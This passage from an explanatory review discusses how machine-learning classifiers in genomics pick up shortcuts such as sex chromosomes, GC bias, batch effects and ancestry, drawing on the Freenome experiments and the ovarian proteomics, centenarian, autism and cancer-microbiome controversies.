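Large networks can fit every training example, including those that contradict the shortcut, and still rely on the shortcut more than small networks do. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks of different sizes on the hair-colour photographs, weighting the rare groups so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6 per cent on its worst group. The largest networks fitted the training data perfectly and had a lower average error, but their error rates on their worst group were above 60 per cent.

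One explanation is that a network that fits every training example must memorise the examples its general rule gets wrong, and that training favours rules with few exceptions. Among 1,000 people in the clinic's data, the sex rule has 100 exceptions and the marker rule has 200, so the sex rule needs less memorisation. In simulations, larger models did worse on the rare groups only if the confounder both matched the label in most samples and was less noisy than the intended signal. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better.

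Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that shortcut learning doesn't require more parameters than samples. They trained a linear model with 300 features on 1,000 samples. One feature always gave the right answer. Another was right 90 per cent of the time, but its values were ten times as large, which has the same effect on training as including a hundred copies of it at normal size. The other 298 were noise. The model fitted the training data perfectly, yet its accuracy fell below 40 per cent when they reversed the second feature's association with the answer.

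They attribute this to margins. A sample's margin is how far the output lies on the correct side of the boundary. When a perfect rule exists, gradient descent with the usual loss function (cross-entropy) tends towards the smallest weights that give every sample a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut takes large values, a small weight on it is enough to give most samples that margin. The model can then use the noise features to memorise the exceptions, and the total weight can still be smaller than the perfect feature would need.

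### Availability against predictivity

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability independently. They generated data with an intended signal that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that was right less often, then multiplied the shortcut's values by different amounts to vary its availability. They measured how much more each model relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would. When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied mainly on it, even though it was less predictive. The effect was stronger in networks with more layers.

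Likewise, in images where a coloured circle was the shortcut and a coloured square the intended signal, enlarging the circle made the network rely on it more. In the bird photographs, shrinking the visible background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" surroundings. Reliance on a confounder therefore depends on the size of its trace in the image as well as its association with the label.

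Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were nearly unbiased, whereas Puli and colleagues' linear model failed badly. The results probably differ because the data did. Hermann's two classes overlapped, so there was a single best solution, and amplification only changed how quickly training reached it. In Puli's data, a rule could separate the classes perfectly, so many solutions fitted equally well and the size of the weights determined which one training reached. Genomic data with far more bins than patients are closer to Puli's case.

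Model size does not have a consistent effect either. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, added a small blue patch to most photographs of blond people and trained networks that passed all their information through a narrow layer. The narrower the layer, the more the network concentrated on the patch, apparently because the patch took little information to encode. Sagawa's small networks did better than large ones, but they were trained with extra weight on the exceptions and could not memorise them.

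### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Newer theory confirms much of this account but adds conditions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses linear regression in which the confounder adds no information once the intended signal is known. With enough samples and no penalty on the weights, the model does not, on average, rely on the confounder. Adding a penalty makes the model rely on it, and more so if the confounder varies mainly along a few strong directions, as thousands of features that each encode sex would. When samples are plentiful, the penalty that gives the lowest error on a random test set lies in the range where this reliance still increases with the penalty, so tuning the penalty in the usual way selects a model that uses the confounder.

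They also showed that a simplified model of a very wide network behaves as if it had such a penalty even when the developers set none. Removing the penalty would not have stopped the clinic's classifier from using sex, because the clinic's marker is imperfect and sex does add information.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies linear networks on data in which most samples form clusters that share the shortcut. The network learns the directions of the largest clusters fastest, and these directions still dominate after training if the samples within each cluster vary enough. Penalising large outputs, which is meant to counter margin maximisation, did not remove the effect, so margin maximisation is only one of several causes.

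*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (June 2026) proves, again for very wide networks, that early in training the network learns a frequent and strong confounder faster than the intended signal. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026) drops the wide-network approximation. In its model, the intended signal is whether two inputs agree, which neither input reveals alone. A confounder with the strongest possible association with the label suppresses this signal. When the association is weaker and constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the signal too, but keeps the shortcut in a separate set of units. Longer training may therefore add the intended signal without removing the confounder.

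Training settings also affect how much a classifier relies on the confounder. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates reduce this reliance. Shah and colleagues had varied the learning rate and three other settings on their artificial data without eliminating it, so the benefit probably depends on the task.

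### How strong must the association be?

A laboratory cannot use this theory to work out what share of its samples can follow the association before the shortcut dominates. Sagawa's theorem assumes that at least 99.95 per cent of the training samples follow it, although the simulations showed the same failure at 90 per cent. Puli's theorem applies when fewer than a tenth of the samples break the association, but its other conditions contain constants with no stated values. The threshold in the previous section's simulated gene data may not apply to other data.

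Measuring availability directly does not yet solve the problem. Lim and colleagues measured it in bird and celebrity photographs and found that the shortcut was more available than the correct label. But they had identified the shortcut by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so the measurement explained a failure they already knew about. They also warn that it can miss shortcuts when a stronger one is present. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that, depending on the dataset and task, a model may learn a shortcut that is not inherently easier than the intended signal.

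For a new blood test, the calculation would also require knowing how strong the tumour's signal is in each bin and how it varies between patients. Developers usually know neither before they train the classifier.

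## Sex chromosomes as a shortcut in genomic classifiers

It is usually hard to predict how strongly a confounder will affect the data. Sex is an exception, because the difference in sex chromosomes affects almost every kind of molecular measurement.

### How molecular data reveal a person's sex

The simplest sign of a person's sex in genomic data is the amount of DNA from each sex chromosome, since women have twice as much DNA from the X as men and none from the Y.

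Gene activity also differs by sex. Cells make RNA copies of their active genes, and laboratories measure gene expression by the amount of this RNA. Early in development, each of a woman's cells uses a gene called XIST to switch off most of one X chromosome. XIST is active only on the X that it silences, so its RNA is plentiful in women and almost absent in men. Genes on the Y chromosome, such as RPS4Y1 and KDM5D, are active only in men. In the blood samples of *Investigation of Variation in Gene Expression Profiling of Human Blood*, the average intensity of XIST was 3,000 in women and nearly zero in men, while that of RPS4Y1 was 1,800 in men and nearly zero in women. Sex accounted for 9.2 per cent of all the variation in the data, and the ten genes most strongly associated with sex were all on X or Y.

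Methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA, also reveals sex, because the silenced X carries many more tags than the active one. *DNA methylation-based sex classifier to predict sex and identify sex chromosome aneuploidy* (Wang, Hannon and colleagues, 2021) compared women and men at about 453,000 sites and found a large difference at 4,345 of them, all but 14 of which were on X or Y.

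A classifier can determine sex from the expression of only a few genes. *Whose sample is it anyway?* describes a method that uses just XIST, RPS4Y1 and KDM5D, which researchers can use to catch mislabelled samples. A six-gene model in *Sex-Specific Transcriptomic Profiles in Psoriatic Lesions* correctly classified the sex of all 3,475 held-out samples. Sex is usually predictable from gene expression in tumours as well. *Systematic Analysis of Sex-Linked Molecular Alterations and Therapies in Cancer* reports AUCs above 0.99 for this task in each of 17 cancers.

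In ordinary human samples, sex is probably easier to detect than almost any disease, but there are exceptions. Some men with lupus have high XIST expression, according to *XIST expression and hypermethylation of the X chromosome in males*. Sex was also harder to detect in the collection of tumours from many mammals in *The Paipu framework enables creation of a large-scale mammalian cancer transcriptomics atlas*, where XIST alone gave an AUC of 0.85, the Y genes gave 0.60, and both together gave 0.93.

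### From a blood sample to 61,775 numbers

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. In someone with cancer, some of these fragments come from the tumour. A sequencing machine reads the fragments, and software finds where each one belongs on a reference genome, a standard human sequence. Liu and colleagues at the blood-testing company Freenome counted the fragments in bins of 50,000 bases, which gave them 61,775 features per person.

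Some samples yield more fragments than others, so they scaled each person's counts to the same total. They then capped extreme values and standardised each bin using its average and spread in the training set. The classifier received only these numbers, with nothing to indicate which bins came from X or Y.

The counts also depend on the chemistry of sequencing. The DNA bases G and C pair through three hydrogen bonds, while A and T pair through two. Fragments rich in G and C therefore behave differently during processing from those rich in A and T, so one kind is overcounted and the other undercounted. The size of this error, called GC bias, varies from sample to sample. Because bins differ in their share of G and C, a biased sample has slightly raised counts in some bins and lowered counts in others across the whole genome.

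Freenome's process tended to lose AT-rich fragments. Liu and colleagues measured the loss with a statistic called AT dropout:

AT dropout = Σ max(*E* − *O*, 0), summed over GC contents from 0 to 50 per cent

*E* is the percentage of the genome made up of regions with a given GC content, and *O* is the percentage of the sample's fragments that come from those regions. The total is 0 for a sample with no bias, and regions with 35 per cent GC add 1 to it if they make up 6 per cent of the genome but supply 5 per cent of the fragments.

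### The Freenome experiments

The dataset contained 520 people with cancer, mostly early colorectal cancer, and 214 healthy people. The company tended to control for known confounders when it collected samples, so the researchers had to introduce confounding deliberately. They used five-fold cross-validation and, in every training set, discarded each man with cancer and each healthy woman with a probability of 0.9. On average, this would leave 196 women and 22 men with cancer, and 12 women and 46 men without it.

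They tested each classifier on all the held-out samples and on a confounded subset of them, chosen to have the same association between sex and cancer as the training set. A developer with only confounded data would see only the score on the confounded subset.

The second experiment had the same design, with GC bias in place of sex. The researchers discarded most healthy samples with an AT dropout below 3.5 and most cancer samples with a dropout above 3.5, so low dropout was correlated with cancer. They excluded the sex chromosomes from this experiment.

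The table gives the average AUCs. The reference is a logistic regression designed with knowledge of the confounder. It excluded the X and Y chromosomes in the sex experiment and used a standard correction for GC bias in the other. ONION and DANN are general correction methods. ONION subtracts patterns in the data associated with the confounder, and DANN trains a neural network while penalising it for encoding the confounder.

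| Method | Sex, confounded subset | Sex, all held-out samples | GC bias, confounded subset | GC bias, all held-out samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Reference | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression with ONION | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| DANN | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Logistic regression looked perfect on the confounded subset but was not much better than chance on all the held-out samples. Its weights suggest that it had learned to detect sex, because the bins on X had weights of the opposite sign to the bins on Y, and women have a second X chromosome instead of a Y. With ONION, the weights on both chromosomes were centred around zero.

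Despite its AUC of 0.59, the logistic regression could probably recognise cancer quite well among people of the same sex. Liu and colleagues describe the full test set as balanced, but women made up 47 per cent of the cancer patients in the dataset and 73 per cent of the healthy people. If the held-out samples had the same proportions, the test mildly reversed the link between sex and cancer found in training, and a classifier that used sex alone would have had an AUC of 0.37. Suppose a classifier ranked people of the same sex as well as the reference did, with an AUC of 0.92, but always ranked women above men. Its overall AUC would be 0.58, close to the observed value. If the logistic regression behaved this way, it would have failed mainly on pairs of a man with cancer and a healthy woman, which would have made up 39 per cent of all pairs.

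The perfect score on the confounded subset fits this explanation slightly less well. About 2 per cent of the pairs there should also have been a man with cancer and a healthy woman, which would have limited the AUC to 0.98. The subset may have contained fewer exceptions than the training set.

The neural network was less consistent. Its AUC on the confounded subset had a standard deviation of 0.25 across folds, so it must have done badly in at least one. It had only 20 hidden units and received 200 summary variables (principal components) instead of the raw bins. This compression did not protect it from the confounder, as its score of 0.61 on the full test set shows.

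ONION's AUC was 0.91 on the full test set but only 0.68 on the confounded subset, whereas a classifier that ignored sex should do about equally well on both, as the reference did. ONION may have overcorrected, so that men tended to score higher than women. That would have raised its AUC on the full test set, where men were more common among the cancer patients, and lowered it on the confounded subset.

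GC bias did less damage than sex, but it would also have misled a developer who tested only on the confounded subset, where the uncorrected logistic regression scored 0.98 and the reference scored 0.86. On all the held-out samples, the reference scored higher, with 0.92 against 0.82. GC bias is also harder to remove than sex because it affects bins on every chromosome, so there is no small group of features to delete.

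Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the confounder separated the two classes perfectly in the training set but not in the test set. The corrected methods' advantage became apparent as the number of samples increased, so adding more confounded data did not remove the need for correction.

### What a deliberately added confounder can prove

Because the researchers created the association themselves, they could identify its effect. Discarding samples also shrank the average training set from about 587 people to 277, but this cannot explain the AUC of 0.59. The reference classifier, which differed only in having no data from the sex chromosomes, trained on the same people and reached 0.92.

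The experiment does not show how often published classifiers rely on sex. It used a strong association, and sex is one of the easiest attributes to record and balance. A company would probably notice if 90 per cent of its cancer samples came from women. GC bias is a more realistic example of a confounder that could go unnoticed, because a laboratory has to calculate it for each sample. Real datasets can also contain several confounders at once, and an experiment that adds one at a time shows little about their combined effect.

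Still, some imbalance is unplanned. Before the researchers discarded any samples, men made up 53 per cent of Freenome's cancer patients and 27 per cent of its healthy volunteers. Classifying every man as a cancer patient and every woman as healthy would have given an AUC of 0.63 on that dataset.

Imbalances like this may be common in public data. In *Large-scale automated detection reveals pervasive sex imbalance in biomedical research*, Valtadoros, Hicks and colleagues (2026) used nine genes to infer the sex of about 230,000 public human samples. Their method was right for 97 per cent of the samples whose sex they already knew. Studies of liver cancer, heart attacks and schizophrenia tended to have more men, even after adjusting for how common each disease is in each sex. Studies of colorectal and pancreatic cancer tended to have more women.

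These figures compare whole studies, so they don't show whether the patients and controls within a study differed in sex ratio. If 80 per cent of both the patients and the controls in a schizophrenia study are men, there is no association between sex and diagnosis for a classifier to exploit. The risk arises when someone combines patients from one study with healthy people from another, because the two studies may have different sex ratios.

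### When sex-linked genes top the list

Developers often rank the features a classifier relies on most. A gene from the X or Y chromosome near the top may indicate a shortcut, depending on how sex was distributed between the groups.

Sarajlic, Plunde and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Models Reveal Sex-Specific Gene Expression in Aortic Valve Calcification*, studied heart valves that surgeons had removed from 18 men and 18 women. They trained several kinds of model to tell calcified tissue from healthy tissue using only genes on the sex chromosomes. All except logistic regression reached 100 per cent accuracy in cross-validation. Knowing a patient's sex would not have helped the models, because the researchers had taken both calcified and healthy tissue from each valve, so both groups of samples came from the same people.

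The study also used an algorithm to search for the best combination of genes by comparing cross-validation results, which tends to inflate the final accuracy, especially with only 36 patients. The X chromosome has hundreds of genes that are active in both sexes, and some of them could respond to calcification in the same way in men and women. The result may therefore not be evidence of sex-dependent processes in calcification, although Sarajlic and colleagues take it as support for them.

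A study can also rule out sex as a shortcut by including only one sex. *Machine learning reveals X chromosome transcriptional signatures that classify systemic lupus erythematosus* describes a lupus classifier built on X-chromosome genes using data only from women.

*Multi-omics analysis identified macrophages as key contributors to sex-related differences* shows how readily an algorithm picks out a sex-linked gene when it helps predict the label. The researchers compared men and women with ulcerative colitis using the lasso, which keeps only the most useful genes. It selected RPS4Y1, which distinguished the sexes with an AUC of 1.0. This was a correct result because the label was sex. But if the label had been colitis, and most of the patients had been men and most of the healthy controls women, the same method could easily have selected RPS4Y1 as a marker of the disease.

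### Deleting X and Y

The obvious remedy is to remove the sex chromosomes from the data. This worked well in Freenome's sex experiment, where the reference classifier had similar AUCs on the two test sets. It doesn't always work, because the autosomes (the other 22 pairs of chromosomes) can also carry information about sex.

One such trace appears if a laboratory scales everyone's counts to the same total and deletes X and Y afterwards. The autosomes contain about 2,875 million bases, X about 156 million and Y about 57 million. With two copies of each autosome, autosomal DNA makes up about 95 per cent of the total in women and 96 to 97 per cent in men, depending on how much of Y the machine can read. After scaling, every autosomal bin is therefore roughly 2 per cent lower in women. The shift is too small to see in a single noisy bin, but it has the same direction in all 57,500, so a classifier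 could detect it by adding them up. Deleting X and Y before scaling avoids the problem.

Measurement errors can also make autosomal methylation data differ between the sexes. Many laboratories measure methylation with arrays covered in short pieces of DNA called probes. Each probe should attach to one place in the genome, but some also attach to similar sequences elsewhere. *Characterization of whole-genome autosomal differences of DNA methylation between men and women* explains that a probe that attaches to both an autosome and a sex chromosome gives a mixture of their methylation values, and this mixture differs between the sexes.

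In *Additional annotation enhances potential for biologically-relevant analysis of the Illumina Infinium HumanMethylation450*, Price, Cotton and colleagues (2013) checked the probes of a popular array by computer and found that 11,412 of the about 474,000 probes meant for autosomes also matched a sex chromosome. They then compared blood samples from 133 men and 128 women and found 75 autosomal probes with a large sex difference, 40 per cent of which also matched X or Y. In *Meta-analysis of human methylation data for evidence of sex-specific autosomal patterns*, McCarthy, Melton and colleagues (2014) describe earlier findings of autosomal sex differences as inconsistent and affected by such probes.

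Laboratories can discard the probes on published lists of cross-reactive probes, but the lists are incomplete. In *Cross-reactive probes on Illumina DNA methylation arrays*, Hop, Zwamborn and colleagues (2020) studied a mutation that causes some cases of the nerve disease ALS, in which a short DNA sequence is repeated many times. Methylation appeared to differ between carriers and non-carriers at 12 sites far from the mutation, but 11 of the 12 probes had ends that resembled the repeated sequence and were probably attaching to it. These probes were missing from earlier lists. A match of 30 or fewer of a probe's 50 bases could be enough for it to attach to the wrong sequence. This case did not involve sex, but probes that partly match X or Y could also be missing from the lists.

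Even a perfect list would leave real biological differences between the sexes. *A cross-cohort analysis of autosomal DNA methylation sex differences* reports 163 autosomal sites in the placenta where methylation differed by sex in two separate groups of samples. Only one of the 163 probes also matched a sex chromosome. The expression of autosomal genes also differs by sex. In the study of 17 cancers, 76 per cent of the genes whose expression differed between men and women with melanoma were on X or Y, but in one type of kidney cancer only 7 per cent were. Deleting the sex chromosomes from the kidney data would therefore leave more than nine-tenths of these genes.

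The clearest example of a trace of sex surviving the removal of X and Y comes from a study of height, *A compact encoding of the genome suitable for machine learning prediction* (Fatapour and Brody, 2025). Fatapour and Brody used data from All of Us, a large American research programme, in which an array had measured the strength of the DNA signal at about 1.8 million positions in each person's genome. They divided each of chromosomes 1 to 22 into quarters and averaged the signal within each quarter, which reduced each genome to 88 numbers. A classifier could use these to tell men from women with an AUC of 0.9988, even though none of the numbers came from X or Y.

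They also trained a model to predict height from age and the same 88 numbers, without including sex as an input. They sorted the 32,364 people in the test set by predicted height, divided them into 50 groups and calculated the average real height of each group. The averages formed two distinct levels instead of rising smoothly, because the model had separated women from men. The averages ranged from about 160 to 178 centimetres. American men are about 14 centimetres taller than women on average, so sex could account for most of that range.

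Fatapour and Brody regard the result as a sign of crosstalk in the measurements. They suspect that some probes meant for chromosomes 1 to 22 respond to the presence of a Y chromosome. Scaling could also have contributed if the software that processed the array adjusted each person's signal to a common overall level.

Sex does predict height, but the same kind of feature could be more misleading in a study of disease. Brody's group had previously used such averages to predict schizophrenia, severe COVID-19, and breast and ovarian cancer. Whether sex could have inflated any of those results depends on how many men and women were among the patients and the controls, and excluding the X and Y chromosomes would not have ruled out that possibility.

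Deletion has a cost too, since some diseases have a real signal on the X chromosome.

### Changing the reference genome

A laboratory that keeps the sex chromosomes must also consider that the values it gets from them depend on its software and reference genome. Stillwell (2026), in *The reference shapes the signal*, compared two public genetic datasets on the same 3,202 people. One used GRCh38, the long-standing reference genome, and the other used T2T-CHM13, a newer one that fills in GRCh38's gaps.

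The choice of reference genome changed basic summaries of the X chromosome. Stillwell calculated how often a woman's two copies differed from each other at the places where her DNA differed from the reference. The average was 60.5 per cent with GRCh38 and 64.4 per cent with the newer T2T-CHM13. The percentage rose because places where both copies differed from the reference in the same way fell by about 7,800 per woman, while places where the two copies differed from each other fell by only about 1,500. The average rose in four of the five ancestry groups and fell slightly among women of African ancestry.

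Stillwell then trained five kinds of classifier to predict ancestry group from six summaries of the X chromosome, which also reveal sex almost perfectly. One of them, the number of positions with a recorded genotype, was about 130,000 in women and 2.7 million in men, because the files record men's single X differently. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the five groups. Guessing would give 20 per cent.

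| Classifier | Men, GRCh38 | Women, GRCh38 | Men, T2T-CHM13 | Women, T2T-CHM13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 55.0% | 68.5% | 57.4% | 73.2% |
| Random forest | 65.8% | 72.2% | 66.4% | 79.3% |
| XGBoost | 65.3% | 72.4% | 66.2% | 77.4% |
| Support vector machine | 45.4% | 60.5% | 39.9% | 41.5% |
| Neural network | 55.0% | 63.6% | 50.9% | 56.4% |

All five classifiers were more accurate for women than for men on both datasets. Moving to T2T-CHM13 widened the gap for the first three and narrowed it for the other two. The support vector machine's gap narrowed only because its accuracy fell more for women (19 percentage points) than for men (about 5). The changes for random forest, XGBoost and the support vector machine remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The logistic regression result reversed direction when Stillwell kept only one person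 from each family.

Stillwell tested ancestry prediction, not diagnosis, and did not examine whether the classifiers used sex as a cue. The two datasets also came from different software pipelines, so the reference genome may not be responsible for the changes. Chromosome 22, which is not a sex chromosome, also changed, by similar amounts in women and men. To isolate the effect of the reference, someone would have to run the same raw data through one pipeline twice, changing only the reference. Stillwell recommends that laboratories switching references in the meantime report results separately for each model and each sex, because a single summary would have hidden the opposite changes in the five classifiers.

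## Batches, laboratories and ancestry in molecular data

Batch effects are harder to check for than sex because often nobody recorded their causes. Measuring a blood sample involves a collection tube, a freezer, reagents, a measuring machine and several programs. A new bottle of reagent or a different machine can slightly shift thousands of the resulting measurements, as GC bias does. Together, these shifts can identify the batch a sample came from.

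Batch effects become confounders when laboratories process cases and controls separately, which often happens for practical reasons. Patients may come from a few specialist clinics, while the data on healthy people come from a public database that another laboratory produced years earlier. In one study of colorectal cancer, the institution that supplied a sample was enough to predict its label. Even a laboratory that processes every sample itself may run all the controls before the patients' samples arrive.

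### A blood test for ovarian cancer

In 2002, Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that the pattern of proteins in a woman's blood could reveal ovarian cancer. Their test correctly identified nearly all the women with cancer (sensitivity) and nearly all those without it (specificity). They used a mass spectrometer, which releases molecules from a chip with a laser and sorts them by the ratio of their mass to their electric charge (m/z). The resulting spectrum gives the strength of the signal at thousands of m/z values. The group, part of a joint programme of the US National Cancer Institute and Food and Drug Administration, put its spectra online, along with two further ovarian datasets.

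Two other teams examined these data and suspected that much of the pattern came from the experiment. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) reported in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* that the signals at two m/z values in the third dataset, 2.79 and 245.2, separated the cancers from the controls perfectly. Even a single amino acid is much heavier than 2.79 units, so a protein could hardly produce a signal there, and the group that ran the experiment had not calibrated the machine for such low values. Baggerly and colleagues therefore treated this region as a negative control. If cancers and controls differ where no biological difference is plausible, the laboratory has probably processed them differently, and that would affect the rest of the spectrum too.

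The original group replied in a published rebuttal that drift in the machine could not explain the result, because it had mixed cancers and controls at random on every chip. It added that the signal at 2.79 might come from small molecules that nobody yet understood. By December 2004, however, the group had stated on its website that it had not randomised these samples.

In an apparent replication, 18 m/z values that another team had found to separate cancers from controls in the second dataset also separated them perfectly in the third. Baggerly and colleagues showed that 18 values picked at random did nearly as well, because the third dataset was so easy to classify. At 13 of the 18 values, the difference between cancers and controls also reversed direction from the second dataset to the third, whereas a real marker of cancer should have a stronger signal in the same group in both.

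The group later claimed 100 per cent sensitivity and specificity with a more precise instrument. This time it had run all the control samples before all the cancer samples, and a machine breakdown mainly affected the later samples. The group replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed to have randomised the experiment. Planned or not, the run order predicted the diagnosis without error, so a classifier could have scored 100 per cent without detecting cancer.

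The blood may still have contained a marker of ovarian cancer. Baggerly and colleagues blamed the study design rather than the instrument, and a better design was feasible. *Searching for early breast cancer biomarkers by serum protein profiling* describes a study that used the same kind of instrument but spread cases and controls randomly and evenly over three batches.

### A genetic signature of long life

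In July 2010, a Boston University team led by Paola Sebastiani and Thomas Perls reported in *Science* that DNA could predict who would live to a very old age. Their model used 150 SNPs, which are positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. It was 77 per cent accurate on a separate set of centenarians and controls.

Laboratories read SNPs with arrays, and different models of array make different mistakes. Scientific American's *Significant faults in "longevity genes" study surface* reported the first criticisms about a week after a Boston team published its study of centenarians. David Goldstein, a geneticist at Duke University, warned that if a study uses one array for its cases and another for its controls, any SNP that the two arrays read differently will appear to be linked to the trait. Kári Stefánsson, the founder of deCODE Genetics, found that at two of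 the SNPs most strongly linked to longevity, an array called the 610-Quad tended to report only the rarer form, even when the person also had the common one. The Boston team had used this array more for centenarians than for controls.

Sebastiani confirmed that the team had tested 108 of its 1,055 centenarians with the 610-Quad, according to CARP's *Scientists Criticize Study on Genetics of Old Age* (2010). If the array had made the mistake every time, a tenth of the centenarians would have appeared to have only the rarer form, easily enough to make a SNP look important. Sebastiani expected the problem to affect only the top two SNPs and not to change the conclusions, but Stefánsson thought it affected all the results.

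*Science* then published an expression of concern, quoted in *What's wrong with these genotypes?*, which criticised the team for neglecting quality control while using several kinds of array. An independent laboratory checked the data, the team removed the doubtful SNPs, and in July 2011 the team retracted the paper. Retraction Watch's *Sebastiani group retracts genetics of aging study from Science* (2011) reprints the notice, in which the team blamed the array and its own quality control but stood by its main findings. *Science* stressed that there had been no misconduct, but its reviewers had found that the corrected data did not meet the journal's standards, which included a reliable replication sample.

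Sebastiani, Solovieff and colleagues (2012) published the corrected version, *Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity in Humans*, in another journal, *PLoS ONE*. In PLOS's *Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity Revisited* (2012), the publisher acknowledged the paper's history and hoped that publication would help others to evaluate it fully. The paper lists the array used for each group:

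| Group | 370 | 610-Quad | 1M | 300 or 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centenarians recruited by the team | 583 | 102 | 176 | 0 |
| Centenarians recruited by a company, Elixir | 209 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Controls recruited by the team | 237 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Controls from a public database | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,877 |

The main comparison had 801 centenarians and 914 controls, and 673 of the controls came from the database. A rule that called everyone on the 300 or 550 array a control, and everyone else a centenarian, would have classified 86 per cent of these people correctly without using their DNA. In the first replication sample, which had 253 Elixir centenarians and 341 database controls, the same rule would have classified everyone correctly. The 2010 study had taken its replication sample from the same two sources, so testing on that sample could not have revealed that a classifier relied on differences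 between arrays.

The 610-Quad alone cannot explain the original 77 per cent accuracy, though, because only 44 of the 253 Elixir centenarians were genotyped on it. A classifier that identified all 44 and had no other information could have averaged at most 59 per cent across centenarians and controls. If the rest of the accuracy was also an artefact, other differences between the arrays must have contributed, as Stefánsson's view implies.

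The corrected model used 281 SNPs and correctly classified 89 per cent of each group in the main comparison. In the first replication sample, it correctly classified only 60 per cent of the centenarians and 58 per cent of the controls, with an AUC of 0.58. The arrays still separated the two groups perfectly in that sample, so the low score suggests that the cleaning had removed most of the artefact. The drop from 89 per cent looks more like ordinary overfitting, because the team had chosen the 281 SNPs from about 244,000 using the people in the main comparison.

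A second replication sample, with 60 older centenarians, gave an AUC of 0.74. Sebastiani and colleagues attribute the improvement to age, since genes may matter more for reaching 107 than for reaching 100. But they had not matched these controls by ancestry and had tested 39 of the 60 centenarians with the 610-Quad. In a follow-up, *Meta-analysis of genetic variants associated with human exceptional longevity*, the team acknowledged that 280 of the 281 SNPs had not reached the usual genome-wide significance threshold and could be false positives.

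### Ancestry and the autism classifier

Ancestry can be a confounder even when a laboratory treats every sample identically. Many genetic variants are slightly more common in some populations than in others, mostly for reasons unrelated to disease. Suppose each of 237 independent variants has a frequency near 50 per cent but is 3 percentage points more common in one population than in another. Any single variant would barely help to tell the populations apart, but a classifier that added up all 237 would identify a person's population correctly about 74 per cent of the time.

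Geneticists call this problem population stratification, and Sebastiani's team faced it too. When the team chose database controls at random, the typical test statistic across the genome was about 1.3 times as large as expected by chance. After it matched controls to centenarians by ancestry, the ratio was 0.99.

In *Predicting the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder using gene pathway analysis*, Skafidas, Testa and colleagues (2014) described a classifier for autism that used 237 SNPs. They trained it on 732 autistic people from an American collection and 123 controls from HapMap, a catalogue of genetic variation in different populations. Its accuracy was 85.6 per cent on held-out people from the same sources, but fell to 71.7 per cent on a validation set that combined autistic people from a second American collection with controls from a British birth cohort.

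The first figure means little, because 243 of the 285 held-out people were autistic, so labelling everyone autistic would have been 85.3 per cent accurate. The second is harder to dismiss because, in the validation set, the classifier was right for about 71 per cent of the autistic people and 72 per cent of the controls.

Belgard (2013) argues in *Save your money* that ancestry probably produced these results. In both American collections, the autistic participants were European Americans of diverse origins. The HapMap controls descended from northern and western Europeans, and the validation controls were British. Belgard and colleagues found that, in a new dataset, the SNPs with the strongest influence on the classifier were equally common in people with and without autism, but their frequencies differed markedly between eastern and western Europeans. A classifier rebuilt from these SNPs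 labelled about 30 per cent of a new autistic group as autistic, and about 30 per cent of the controls. It also labelled about 30 per cent of a group of Finns from an unrelated study as autistic, but far fewer western Europeans.

In the original paper, Skafidas and colleagues classified people who scored above 3.93 as autistic, yet the unaffected siblings of autistic people scored 4.74 on average. The researchers took relatives' raised scores as support for a genetic basis, but siblings share ancestry as well as genes for autism, so a classifier that relied on ancestry would also give them raised scores. Although 83 per cent of the autistic people in the training set were male, compared with 49 per cent of the controls, sex was probably not the shortcut, because the mothers and fathers of autistic people had similar average scores.

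Belgard's team could rebuild only part of the algorithm because the full version was proprietary, which weakened their critique. Skafidas and colleagues had found that accuracy fell to 72 per cent with the 60 most heavily weighted SNPs and to 58 per cent with 30, so a partial version might fail to detect autism even if the full one worked. In reply, Skafidas and colleagues published all 237 SNPs with their weights and tested them on healthy Finnish and British people. Still, the missing part would not explain why the rebuilt classifier gave different results for Finns and western Europeans. The validation set could not show whether the classifier detected autism or ancestry, because its cases and controls differed in ancestry in much the same way as those in the training set.

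### How normalisation can mark a cancer type

In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that different cancers contain different microbes, based on 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. Most of their classifiers were 95 to 100 per cent accurate, and some identified a cancer from traces of microbial DNA in the patient's blood.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) became suspicious because many of the classifiers relied on microbes never reported in humans, including some known only from the ocean or extreme environments. They found two errors, which they describe in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*.

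The first concerned the microbe counts. Most of the DNA in a tumour sample is human, so Poore's group discarded the fragments that matched a human reference genome and compared the rest with a database of microbial genomes. In the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked, this step had missed an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human fragments per sample. Some genomes in the database contained human DNA by mistake, so the software counted human fragments as microbial. The original analysis found an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per bladder cancer sample, whereas the new analysis found 36.

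Inflated counts don't necessarily differ between cancers. But the human reference genome used for each sample depended on when the sample was processed, so the number of leftover human fragments could have differed between batches.

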